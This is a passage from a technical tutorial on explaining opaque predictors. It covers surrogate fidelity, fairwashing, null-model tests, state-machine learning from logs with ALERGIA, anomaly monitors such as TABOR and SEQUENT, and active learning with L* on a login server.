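A surrogate can match every output and still misdescribe how the predictor computes it, as the modular addition network showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Fidelity measures only behavioural faithfulness, and someone who can only query a predictor cannot directly measure explanatory faithfulness.

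*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which concerns outputs, from internal fidelity, which concerns the decision process. A common but indirect and fairly crude way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the features by importance in each model and correlate the two rankings. One such correlation, Kendall's τ, is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the order is failures, client type, hour for the detector and failures, hour, client type for the tree, two of the three pairs match and τ is 1/3.

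A low correlation is a useful warning, but models can produce similar outputs while relying on their features to different degrees. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple linear formula, trained five kinds of model that all achieved low error, and calculated each feature's contribution. Credit utilisation matters slightly more than past delinquencies in the formula, but two of the five models reversed that order. The differences were small, but the problem was also simple, with only four independent features and no interactions between them.

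Correlated features make it harder to tell whether a surrogate relies on the same features as its predictor. If nearly all scripts run at night, a surrogate tree can use the hour where the detector uses the client type and still match it on almost every logged session. The analyst can distinguish the two features by sending the detector artificial sessions that change the client type and keep the hour fixed. This shows which feature the detector's outputs depend on, but not the intermediate steps that produce them.

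### Surrogates that make a predictor look fair

These tests assume that whoever fitted the surrogate wanted it to describe the predictor accurately, but the owner of an unfair predictor may prefer a flattering description. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that fears an audit or a complaint and presents a surrogate that is fairer than the predictor it supposedly explains. The surrogate has to explain the predictor's decisions about a set of people, whom the paper calls the *suing group*.

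Their algorithm, LaundryML, lists many short sets of rules that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + a penalty for length

Disagreement is the share of the suing group for which the rules and the predictor differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the rules give them the positive prediction. A higher β produces rules that look fairer but match the predictor somewhat less closely. The company can then pick whichever result suits it.

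Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, predictors that combine many decision trees. One predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether an offender would reoffend within two years. They selected the rule list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the forest.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Forest's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
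|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income surrogate is more worrying because an auditor who required 90% fidelity would have accepted it and rejected the reoffending surrogate. A tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the income forest but last for its surrogate, so comparing the rankings would have revealed the manipulation. But an auditor who receives only the surrogate cannot make that comparison, because it requires access to the forest.

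Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate, because the rules had to match only one output. With β at 0.9, Aïvodji and colleagues found a completely fair rule list for every rejected woman they considered in the income data.

The 2019 experiments also suggested that an auditor might catch a manipulated surrogate by testing it on new people, because fidelity was slightly lower outside the suing group. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using four data sets, four kinds of predictor and four definitions of fairness. The manipulated surrogates had about the same fidelity on new people as on the suing group. They also transferred to other predictors, so replacing the predictor would not necessarily expose them either. Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that changes in fidelity alone are not a workable way to detect fairwashing.

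In the 2021 experiments, surrogates that at least halved the predictor's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit default and 81% on reoffending. The credit predictors had unfairness gaps of only 0.01 to 0.04, so halving them took very little manipulation. The reoffending predictors had the largest gaps, from 0.14 to 0.31, and their surrogates lost fidelity most noticeably. Large unfairness seems harder to hide than small unfairness, at least with surrogates this simple.

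Later work proposes checks beyond average fidelity. One is to find many surrogates with nearly the same fidelity and measure how much their fairness varies. If fairness varies widely, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence of a fair predictor. Another is to compare fidelity across groups of people, the same kind of comparison that exposed the login tree's problem with scripts. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference in fidelity between groups, and that fairwashing "cannot be completely eliminated in general". *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) likewise calls it an open problem to design audits that withstand advanced manipulation.

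The test data can also be misleading. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) measures how much a data set has to change before it passes a common fairness threshold. On the income data, the original and altered versions differed little under all eight methods of manipulation when only group membership and prediction were compared. When the comparison included the other features, the measured distance became infinite for five of the eight. An auditor who insists on complete records is therefore more likely to notice the manipulation, and one who draws the sample independently avoids much of the problem.

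### Testing against alternatives

A surrogate can also mislead unintentionally. In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents the same kind of false discovery in AI, where many explanation methods produce plausible results for networks with random weights.

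The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model that someone has fitted for a declared task. A task has three parts: a distribution μ of queries about the system, a class E of admissible surrogates, and a measure D of the error in each answer. The risk of a surrogate e is its average error:

L(e) = average over queries q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, answer of e to q)

For the login tree, the queries are sessions, the class is trees with at most two tests, and D is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The risk is just 1 minus fidelity, or 4%. The framework is more useful for raising further questions than for calculating this number.

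The *residual risk* is the lowest risk that any surrogate in the chosen class can achieve. If no tree with two tests has a risk below 4%, a better algorithm for fitting such trees won't get below 4% either, and the analyst needs a larger tree or different features.

*Identifiability* means that only one surrogate in the class achieves the lowest risk. The paper gives a very small network as a counterexample. It copies its input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that includes only A reproduces every output, as does one that includes only B, and the two are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 distinguishes them, because the network then outputs 1 while the explanation with only B predicts 0. Until someone runs such a test, a report should say that several explanations fit.

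An analyst with only query access cannot set the values of internal nodes, but can look for sessions on which two equally good trees give different outputs and run the detector on those. If some surrogate in the class fits perfectly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect fits but not enlarge it.

The paper also recommends a statistical test against a *null model*, a version of the system without the structure that the explanation claims to find. The analyst applies the same method to B null models, counts how many score at least as well as the real one, and calculates

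p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

In one experiment, researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to detect whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers were distinguishable from probes on the random copies.

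For a surrogate, shuffling the detector's outputs among the sessions gives a more natural null model than using random weights, since a tree that accurately describes a random network is still an accurate description. The analyst shuffles the outputs and refits the tree 99 times, and each refitted tree should have a fidelity near 90%. If none reaches 96%, p is 0.01.

This test is easy to pass, as such tests generally are, according to the paper. Passing it shows that the tree has captured some pattern in the detector, but not that the hour belongs in the rule. To show that, the analyst has to compare the tree with a rival that leaves out the hour or uses the client type instead. Under the framework, analysts can also still declare a task that favours their preferred explanation, although readers can see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

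### Whether to explain a black box at all

Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. Bewley cites her 2019 paper for the view that removing the black box may be the right aim, and Li cites it for the danger that explanations added afterwards can misrepresent the predictor.

This argument is strong because surrogates have limited fidelity. A surrogate that matched the predictor on every input could replace it. Any other surrogate will give some people a wrong account of the decision about them, and they can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Li mentions the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give a specific reason when they refuse a loan. If a lender's surrogate were as good as the login tree, it would approve one in five of the applicants whom the predictor refused, so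 it could give them no reason for the refusal.

The main drawback could be lower accuracy. Li notes that interpretable models remain competitive in credit scoring and argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not fundamental. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, a loss many organisations might accept. But the experiments used small data sets and networks from the 1990s, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost on harder problems.

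Often, though, the person who needs an explanation cannot choose the model, which may already be in use or belong to someone else. Aïvodji and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that transparent design requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses the model, while an outside auditor may have to build a surrogate without that cooperation. Their results show why the auditor should fit the surrogate rather than accept the owner's.

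Another reply is that a simplified model can be useful even though it is wrong in places. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. To trust a surrogate in the same way, people need to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody has checked. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers generally avoided this work, and warned that without it a surrogate is "at worst misleading".

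Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, is more optimistic about non-experts. He compares very small surrogates to the toy models of science, which are highly idealised models that help people understand a phenomenon without describing it accurately. Someone could similarly learn from a short rule list which features most affect a predictor's output and in which direction, provided the features are meaningful to them. Páez acknowledges that toy surrogates differ importantly from toy models in science because they are about another model rather than the world.

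The two positions are partly compatible. The two-test login tree is a decent introduction to how the detector treats browsers and the mobile app, but a bad basis for telling the owner of a script why the detector flagged it. Non-experts gain most from a very simple model but are also the least likely to know its limits, and experiments in which surrogates misled their users suggest that this is a real risk. On balance, Rudin's advice is the better default for an organisation building its own predictor for important decisions. For everyone else, a surrogate may be the best option available, but it needs thorough testing.

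### A checklist

1. Decide whether the readable model will replace the predictor or describe it. For a replacement, measure accuracy against true outcomes. The remaining steps are for a description.
2. Before fitting anything, write down which inputs the surrogate should cover, how large it may be and what counts as a mismatch.
3. Draw a test sample that played no part in the fitting, and run the predictor on it directly. Do not rely on outputs or a sample chosen by someone with an interest in the result.
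4. Calculate fidelity alongside the score of a rule that always gives the most common output. For rare outputs such as alerts, also report how many the surrogate reproduces.
5. Break fidelity down by the groups that matter, such as client types or groups of people, and give the size of each group. If true outcomes are available, include the predictor's mistakes as a separate group.
6. Recalculate the average for mixtures of inputs that could plausibly occur later, and compare it with the simple rule's score on the same mixture.
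7. Refit the surrogate on different samples and on shuffled outputs. If several surrogates do about equally well, find inputs on which they differ and query the predictor there. Report all those that survive.
8. State where the surrogate holds, where it fails and what remains untested. Unless there is separate evidence about internal steps, limit the claim to outputs, and don't present a finding about the detector as a finding about attackers.
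9. Repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the predictor or the mix of inputs changes noticeably.

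## Learning a state machine from recorded traces

Passive learning infers a state machine from recorded traces. Because it uses only the log, it cannot determine what the system would have done in situations that never came up. The analyst collects traces, translates their entries into event symbols, arranges them in a tree, merges states that continue in similar ways, and tests the result on traces that were set aside. Before merging, the tree contains only the recorded sequences, and each merge adds a prediction about unrecorded behavior that may be wrong.

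### From log entries to event symbols

Suppose the login server's owner takes 100 traces from an ordinary week, before the patient attacker appeared. Each trace covers one account and joins its connections in order, so that reconnections stay visible.

Raw entries contain times, addresses, client types and other details. *Trace abstraction* maps these entries to a small set of symbols, here connect, disconnect, fail, login (a successful one) and lock, which leave out the hour and the client type. A bad mapping is hard to repair later. If failed and successful logins shared one symbol, for instance, the machine could not represent the lockout.

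Numeric data make this step harder. Faghihi (2026) learned state machines of an aircraft autopilot from numeric simulation traces, and describes the main difficulty as the assumption of standard automata learning that the alphabet is finite. Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022), in *Learning State Machines to Monitor and Detect Anomalies on a Kubernetes Cluster*, had a similar problem with network traffic. Their records summarise each network flow by its protocol, the number of bytes and the duration. A separate symbol for every combination of raw values would have produced an enormous alphabet, so they tried three encodings:

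- *Percentile encoding* sorts the values of each numeric feature into bins.
- *Frequency encoding* gives every common value its own symbol and bins only the rare ones.
- *Contextual frequency encoding* counts which values come just before and just after each value, then groups values with similar neighbours.

The third encoding worked best for detecting attacks, but its symbols are cluster numbers, which mean nothing on their own. Nadeem and colleagues point out that some security studies turn an interpretable model into a black box by replacing feature names with integers. A state machine with transitions labelled by cluster numbers has the same problem unless someone records which traffic each number represents.

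### The prefix tree

After abstraction, the owner's log contains only six different traces.

| Trace | Count |
|---|---|
| connect, login | 70 |
| connect, fail, login | 3 |
| connect, fail, fail, fail, lock | 2 |
| connect, fail, disconnect, connect, login | 10 |
| connect, fail, disconnect, connect, fail, login | 5 |
| connect, fail, disconnect, connect, fail, disconnect, connect, login | 10 |

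A *prefix tree* has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace, including the empty one. Traces share a path until they first differ, then branch. This log gives a tree with 16 states.

All 100 traces pass through the state after the first "connect", which the analyst labels "start". From there, 70 log in and 30 fail. Of the 30 that fail, 25 disconnect and connect again, reaching a state labelled "reconnected". From that state, 15 fail again and 10 log in.

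The tree accepts only the traces in the log. Its longest path has eight events, so it rejects any longer trace. Merging states removes limits like this by creating loops.

### Merging states with similar futures

Two states in the tree may represent the same server state, reached by different sequences of events. If they do, the same events should be able to follow both. State-merging algorithms therefore take similar later events in the traces as a sign that two states are the same, and merge them.

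The *k-tails* method merges two states if the same sequences of up to k events follow them. With k = 1, "start" and "reconnected" match, since either a login or a failure can come next. With k = 2 they don't, because "fail, fail" follows "start" but never "reconnected". The result doesn't depend on how often each sequence occurs, so two traces that ended in a lock are enough to prevent the merge.

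ALERGIA, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, compares frequencies. For each state it counts the arrivals n and the number f of those arrivals that continue with a given event. Two states are compatible on that event if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ · ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. With probability at least 1 − α, the observed frequency for a state with n arrivals is within √(½ · ln(2/α))/√n of the true value. If both states have the same true probability, their observed frequencies should differ by less than the sum of their two margins.

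At a significance level α of 0.05, the square root of ½ · ln(40) is about 1.36. In the login log a failure follows "start" in 30 of 100 cases and "reconnected" in 15 of 25, a difference of 0.30. The threshold is

1.36 × (1/√100 + 1/√25) = 1.36 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41

The difference is smaller, so the states pass. They pass on logins too, where the frequencies are 0.70 and 0.40.

ALERGIA repeats the test for every event, for the share of traces that end at each state, and for each later pair of states reached by the same events. For example, the states after the next failure have 30 and 15 arrivals, and their largest difference is 0.23, below their threshold of 0.60. Every pair passes, so the algorithm merges "reconnected" into "start" and combines the branches below them. It works outwards from the root, comparing each new state with those it has already kept.

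With ten times the data and the same rates, a failure follows one state in 300 of 1,000 cases and the other in 150 of 250. The difference is still 0.30, but the threshold falls to about 0.13, so the states stay separate.

The test separates states only when the difference between them is large. In the smaller log, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be significant in an ordinary test for comparing two proportions. Lowering α raises ALERGIA's threshold further, and at α = 0.01 it would be 0.49.

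Rare states are a worse problem. Only two traces reach the state after two failures in one connection. When ALERGIA compares it with a state that has 100 arrivals, the threshold is 1.10. Two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, so the test always passes. ALERGIA would merge this state with the root of the tree, as if two failures returned the server to its state before anyone connected. An analyst can prevent this by setting a minimum count and leaving rarer states unmerged. With a minimum of five, the login log yields a machine with seven states: disconnected, connected with no failures, one failure, two failures, three failures, locked, and logged in.

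### What the merge predicts

In the seven-state machine, a client that fails once and then reconnects returns to "start" and needs three more failures to trigger a lock. The machine therefore predicts that reconnecting resets the failure counter.

No recorded trace confirms this. Nobody in the log failed more than once after reconnecting from a first failure, and nobody failed for a third time across several connections. A server that carried the count over would have produced the same 100 traces. The algorithm merged the two states because the test found no significant difference between them, but with 25 arrivals at one of the states, the test could easily have missed a difference.

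The prediction is correct for this server, but partly by luck. With a log ten times larger, the states remain separate, and the resulting larger machine has no transition for a third failure after a reconnection, so it can't be used to predict the counter's behavior.

The reason for the separation is also misleading. Clients fail more often after reconnecting, perhaps because many have forgotten their password, but this reflects the users' behavior rather than the server's lockout. ALERGIA cannot distinguish the two because a trace records both. More data of the same kind would describe the server and its users together more accurately, which may not be what the owner wants to know.

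### Why positive examples are not enough

A *regular language* is a set of sequences that some state machine with finitely many states accepts. A log normally contains only positive examples, meaning sequences that did occur. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no method can identify every regular language from positive examples alone. This holds even though he counts a method as successful if it eventually settles on the right language, however many examples and revisions it needs.

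The argument uses a family of invented servers. One allows at most three failures per connection, another at most four, and so on, while one more server allows any number. Someone shows the learner connections with up to three failures. These may come from the server with a limit of three, so a successful learner must eventually settle on that server. Once it does, they show it a connection with four failures, then more connections with up to four, until it guesses a limit of four. Then they show it a connection with five failures.

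The server without a limit could produce all of these examples, but the learner never stops changing its guess. If it guessed "no limit" early on to avoid this, it would be wrong whenever there is a limit, and no positive example could correct it, because an unlimited server can do everything a limited one can.

A learned machine can therefore allow behaviour that never occurs in the real system, and omit behaviour that nobody happened to record. If the owner had repaired the counter before that week, the log and the login machine learned from it would have been unchanged, so the machine would allow long runs of failures across connections that the repaired system would not. The machine also has no way to disconnect after two failures, as the patient attacker does, because everyone in the log who failed twice in one connection went on to fail a third time.

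Gold's result rules out a guarantee for all regular languages, but particular machines can still be learned. An algorithm can recover the right machine if it also has negative examples, which are sequences known to be impossible, and if the sample includes, for every pair of states, a continuation that is possible from one and impossible from the other. For example, the algorithm can tell whether reconnecting after one failure resets the counter if the sample shows whether two more failures can be followed by a lock.

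Frequencies can also make up for missing negative examples. If a system generates traces independently from fixed probabilities, an event that never follows a state in a very large sample is probably impossible there. Under this assumption, Carrasco and Oncina's later state-merging method finds the correct structure once the sample is large enough. According to their 1999 paper, *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, its running time grows only linearly with sample size. Server logs fit the assumption rather badly, because users change their habits and attackers deliberately do things that ordinary users never try.

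### Replay fitness and precision

The usual way to test a learned machine is to replay traces on it. *Replay fitness* is the share of a trace's events that the machine can reproduce in order. For a whole log, it is the share across all the log's events.

The patient attacker's trace is connect, fail, fail, disconnect, connect, fail. The seven-state machine reproduces the first three events but then has no transition for "disconnect". If the replay stops there, fitness is 50%. If it returns to the root and continues, the machine also reproduces the last two events, and fitness is 83%. Any report of replay fitness should therefore state which rule the analyst used. FlexFringe, a widely used program for learning state machines, stops by default. Cao, Panichella and colleagues (2024) set it to restart in *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection* because they wanted to count state visits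 over complete traces.

A machine with one state and a loop for each of the five symbols can reproduce any sequence, so its fitness is 100% on every possible log, even though it contains no information about the server. *Precision* measures how well a machine excludes behaviour that the system does not show.

One way to calculate precision is to make two counts at every point in the log where another event follows. The analyst counts the different events that the machine allows next, and the different events that followed the same history anywhere in the log. Each count is summed over all the points, and precision is the second total divided by the first. The login log has 319 such points. The one-state machine allows five events at each, for a total of 1,595, and the log's total is 519, so the machine's precision is about 0.33.

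| Machine | States | Fitness on the log | Precision on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with five loops | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Learned machine | 7 | 100% | 95% |
| Prefix tree | 16 | 100% | 100% |

The prefix tree gets perfect scores because it has memorised the log. The analyst should therefore hold back some traces from the learning and replay them afterwards, because the tree will fail on any new sequence.

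Ideally, precision would compare the machine with everything the system can do, but the analyst has only the log. The learned machine loses five percentage points solely because it allows a third failure after reconnections. The actual server allows this too, so the score penalises the machine for the one behaviour it correctly inferred beyond the log.

Held-out traces from the same week may not correct this. If they also contain no third failure after a reconnection, the tree and the learned machine will have the same fitness on them. Testing the prediction requires a log that includes clients who behave differently, such as the patient attacker.

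### Monitoring a water-treatment plant

Researchers have mostly used state machines learned from logs for monitoring. They learn a model from normal operation and raise an alarm when new traces do not fit it. Normal behaviour missing from the log causes false alarms, and merging states may hide attacks if it makes the model accept too many traces.

*TABOR* (Lin, Adepu and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to Secure Water Treatment, a scaled-down plant in Singapore that produces five gallons of filtered water a minute. *Using datasets from industrial control systems for cyber security research and education* (Lin, Verwer and colleagues, 2020) describes the data. The plant ran continuously for 11 days while a recorder sampled 51 sensors and actuators every second. It operated normally for the first seven days, and the plant's operators carried out 36 attack scenarios during the other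 four.

The TABOR method groups the sensors and actuators by controller and converts each signal into symbols. For the water level in one tank, these include "slowly up", "quickly up", "constant" and "quickly down". The method then learns a *timed automaton* from the normal days, which is a state machine whose transitions also depend on elapsed time. One loop in the tank's automaton goes through those four symbols in order, and an engineer can recognise it as the tank filling and then emptying into the next stage.

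Timing separates behaviours that share the same symbol. The initial state has three transitions for a slow rise: one for 45 long rises, one for 39 shorter ones, and one for five very short ones. The last leads to a "sink" state for sequences too rare to model. Using a sink state is another way to handle the rare states that mislead ALERGIA's test.

A second model, a *Bayesian network*, represents how the sensors and actuators depend on each other. For example, the network assigns zero probability to a rapid fall in the water level when a certain valve and a certain pump are both closed. An alarm goes off if a new trace requires a transition that the automaton lacks, or a combination to which the network assigns zero probability. Operators can see which sensor or actuator was involved and compare it with the known details of each attack.

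Lin and colleagues found that TABOR had better precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and a shorter running time than a support vector machine and a deep neural network. The comparison used the same public data set for all three methods, which makes it more convincing than most. However, it covers a single plant, where seven days are enough to see a tank fill and empty many times. Such regular cycles are probably much easier to learn than the behaviour of people logging in to a server.

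### Monitoring a Kubernetes cluster

Cao and colleagues built a small Kubernetes cluster with one coordinating machine and three workers, running a blog, a guestbook and a login server. They recorded its network traffic for two hours. In the first hour, thirty people used the applications normally. In the second, people kept using them while the researchers launched three attacks: taking over the cluster through a flaw in the guestbook, overloading the login server with very long passwords, and planting a program that mines bitcoin.

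They built a prefix tree from the first hour and merged its states into a *probabilistic* state machine, which assigns a probability to every transition. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path. In a small example from the paper, a trace of four events has probability 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.096. Traces with very low probabilities trigger an alarm.

They tried each encoding with four ways of sorting the traffic into traces: by connection, by source, by destination and by time. The table gives the range over the four. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attack traces the method flags and the share of harmless traces it does not flag. The F₁ score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

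| Method | Balanced accuracy | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|
| State machine, percentile encoding | 88.3–88.8% | 0.702–0.715 |
| State machine, frequency encoding | 79.6–82.8% | 0.655–0.689 |
| State machine, contextual frequency encoding | 98.8–99.2% | 0.967–0.982 |
| Isolation forest | 37.3–37.5% | 0.0006 |

The encoding made much more difference than the sorting. The highest figure, 99.2%, is the best of twelve combinations on the same test hour, so it is probably a little too high. The comparison with the isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, is not very informative. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the forest's 37% suggests that it was unsuited to these data or badly configured.

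These scores also don't measure how well the machine describes the cluster. It could misrepresent how the cluster works and still score 99.2%, as long as it gave the three attacks low probabilities.

In 2024, Cao and colleagues, a team that partly overlapped with the earlier one, tested a probabilistic state machine on the same two hours of traffic and got a very different result. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack trace gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The state machine scored 0.041, so it almost always rated the attack trace as more normal than the harmless one.

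Their explanation is that attacks often consist of common-looking traffic, while plenty of harmless traffic is rare. Their own method, SEQUENT, uses the same kind of machine but ignores how probable a trace is. It counts how often traces visit each state, and the score rises with

log((visits so far + 1) / (visits in training + 1))

A thousand ordinary-looking requests would then stand out because of their number. SEQUENT scored 0.978 on the Kubernetes data. On two other network traffic datasets, it scored 0.874 and 0.933, compared with 0.142 and 0.257 for the state machine without the counts.

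The 2022 and 2024 results for the plain state machine are hard to reconcile. The later study added the number of packets as a feature and measured ranking instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an AUC of 0.041 reflects a real pattern, since reversing the ranking would give 0.959. Changing the features or their encoding can apparently determine whether a state machine scores the same attacks as rare or common. It therefore makes sense to test such a monitor with exactly the abstraction it will use in operation.

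States are also useful for sorting alarms. SEQUENT groups alarms by the state that contributed most to the score and links each group to the original traffic. In one of the paper's examples, the largest group contained 18,646 traces from a program that sends spam, and the linked records pointed to the port for sending email. Another group contained 3,182 traces of ordinary internet address lookups, so an analyst could dismiss them all after reading a few. The analyst would rely mostly on the linked records to understand a group, because the states themselves have only numbers.

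Visit counts have weaknesses of their own. A sudden large increase in harmless activity raises an alarm, and an attacker can imitate normal behaviour. When Cao and colleagues replaced each window of ten attack records with a different window copied from normal traffic, SEQUENT's AUC on the Kubernetes data fell to 0.155. They argue that such an attacker would only be replaying harmless traffic, which no monitor could distinguish from the original. That is true of exact copies, but the argument doesn't settle how much an attacker could achieve with sequences that are only nearly normal.

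## Learning a state machine by querying a running system

Active learning infers a state machine by choosing inputs, sending them to a running system and observing the replies. The analyst has to decide which input sequences to try and when to stop. Replies alone can't show when to stop, because infinitely many state machines fit any finite set of replies.

The standard method is L\*, which Dana Angluin introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It needs a teacher who answers two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether a sequence belongs to the language the learner is trying to identify. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the machine is wrong. Angluin showed that a learner with such a teacher can identify every regular language exactly,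 which Gold had proved impossible from positive examples alone. The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the smallest correct machine and the length of the counterexamples.

### L\* on the login server

A server replies with messages rather than yes or no, so researchers use a version of L\* that learns a *Mealy machine*, a state machine that gives an output for every input. Instead of a membership query, the analyst makes an *output query*, sending a sequence of inputs and recording the replies. In work on protocol implementations, such as *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, researchers reset the system before every query. For the login server, a reset could mean creating a new account on a test copy. Without a reset, failures from one query might count towards the next.

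The analyst uses three inputs: connect, fail (a wrong password) and close (called "disconnect" in the log). The server can reply "open", "refused", "lock" or "closed". It ignores inputs that make no sense, such as closing a connection that isn't open, and it ignores all inputs after locking the account.

With these inputs, the specification needs seven states: disconnected after zero, one or two failures, connected after zero, one or two failures, and locked. The server resets the failure count when a client disconnects, so it has only one disconnected state and five states in total. (The seven-state machine learned from the log was different because it had a state for successful logins and a separate event for the lock.) The analyst has the specification but doesn't yet know how the server behaves.

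L\* keeps an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that brings the server into some state, and each column for a continuation of that sequence. Each cell holds the server's last reply to the continuation. L\* treats two sequences with identical rows as the same state until some continuation produces different replies. Merging recorded traces uses much the same idea, but with L\* the analyst can fill in any missing entry by querying the server.

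The table starts with one row, for the empty sequence, and three columns, one for each input. A new client gets "open" on connecting and no reply to the other two inputs. L\* then extends the empty sequence by each input. The table is *closed* if every extended sequence has the same row as some sequence already in the main part of the table. It isn't closed at first, because after "connect" the server ignores a second connect, refuses a wrong password and confirms a close, which matches no row in the main part. L\* moves "connect" into the main part and extends it as well. The new rows all match existing ones, so after 21 queries the table is closed, with two rows in its main part.

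Each distinct row becomes a state of the first *hypothesis*, and the extended rows supply the transitions. This hypothesis has two states, disconnected and connected. A wrong password in the connected state leaves the client connected, so the hypothesis predicts that a client can keep guessing forever.

Three failures in one connection refute the hypothesis, because the server replies "lock". L\* adds the counterexample (connect, fail, fail, fail) and all its shorter beginnings to the table. The table must also be *consistent*, meaning that sequences with identical rows still have identical rows after the same further input, and now it isn't. "Connect" and "connect, fail" have identical rows in the three original columns, but after one more failure their rows differ, because the next wrong password gets "refused" in the first case and "lock" in the second. L\* therefore adds the column "fail,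 fail", which tells them apart.

| Inputs so far | connect | fail | close | fail, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | open | no reply | no reply | no reply |
| connect | no reply | refused | closed | refused |
| connect, fail | no reply | refused | closed | lock |
| connect, fail, fail | no reply | lock | closed | no reply |
| connect, fail, fail, fail | no reply | no reply | no reply | no reply |

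Each of the eleven extended rows matches one of these five, so the second hypothesis has five states. It is the correct machine for this server, but the analyst has no good reason to believe that yet, because no query so far includes a wrong password after reconnecting. In all four columns, a client that closes the connection after two failures looks like one that has never connected, and this would also be true of a repaired server. L\* would propose the same five states for both servers, and only an equivalence query could distinguish them.

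### Tests in place of a teacher

Answering an equivalence query about a running server requires already knowing its state machine, so the analyst has to search for counterexamples by testing instead.

A specification makes the search much easier. A program can compare the seven-state specification with the five-state hypothesis and list the shortest sequences on which they differ. One of these is connect, fail, fail, close, connect, fail. The specification requires the server to lock the account at the last step, but the hypothesis predicts only a refusal. When the analyst sends the sequence, the server refuses the password but does not lock the account. This run confirms the fault even if the rest of the hypothesis is wrong.

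A repaired server would have locked the account, giving L\* a new counterexample. The third hypothesis would then have six states. It would keep a count of two failures across a reconnection but still reset a count of one, so L\* would need another counterexample (connect, fail, close, connect, fail, fail) to find all seven states.

Often there is no specification to compare with, or the analyst wants to find faults that it doesn't mention. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaced the equivalence query with random tests. The learner draws sequences from some distribution and compares the replies with the hypothesis. A mismatch serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) writes out her number of tests for the i-th hypothesis:

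qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2), rounded up

Here ε is the share of test sequences on which the final machine may be wrong, and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a worse machine than that. For an error of 1%, a failure probability of 5% and the third hypothesis, the formula gives

100 × (2.996 + 2.079) = 507.5

so the analyst needs 508 tests.

If a hypothesis is wrong on more than ε of the sequences, a single test misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, and q tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. The formula sets q so that this second probability is at most δ/2ⁱ. The allowances δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ, however many hypotheses the learner goes through. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) derives the same bound round by round for a related algorithm. Each new hypothesis needs only about 69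 more tests than the one before, but tightening the error from 1% to 0.1% would raise the 508 tests to 5,076.

An error of 1% can be too much. Take the six-state hypothesis about the repaired server, and suppose that each test consists of six inputs chosen at random. There are 3⁶ = 729 such sequences, and exactly one of them exposes the mistake. The hypothesis is wrong on about 0.14% of sequences, well within the tolerance, and the chance that all 508 tests miss it is

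(1 − 1/729)^508 ≈ 50%

Longer tests would do better on this server, but the guarantee is still an average over the test distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution.

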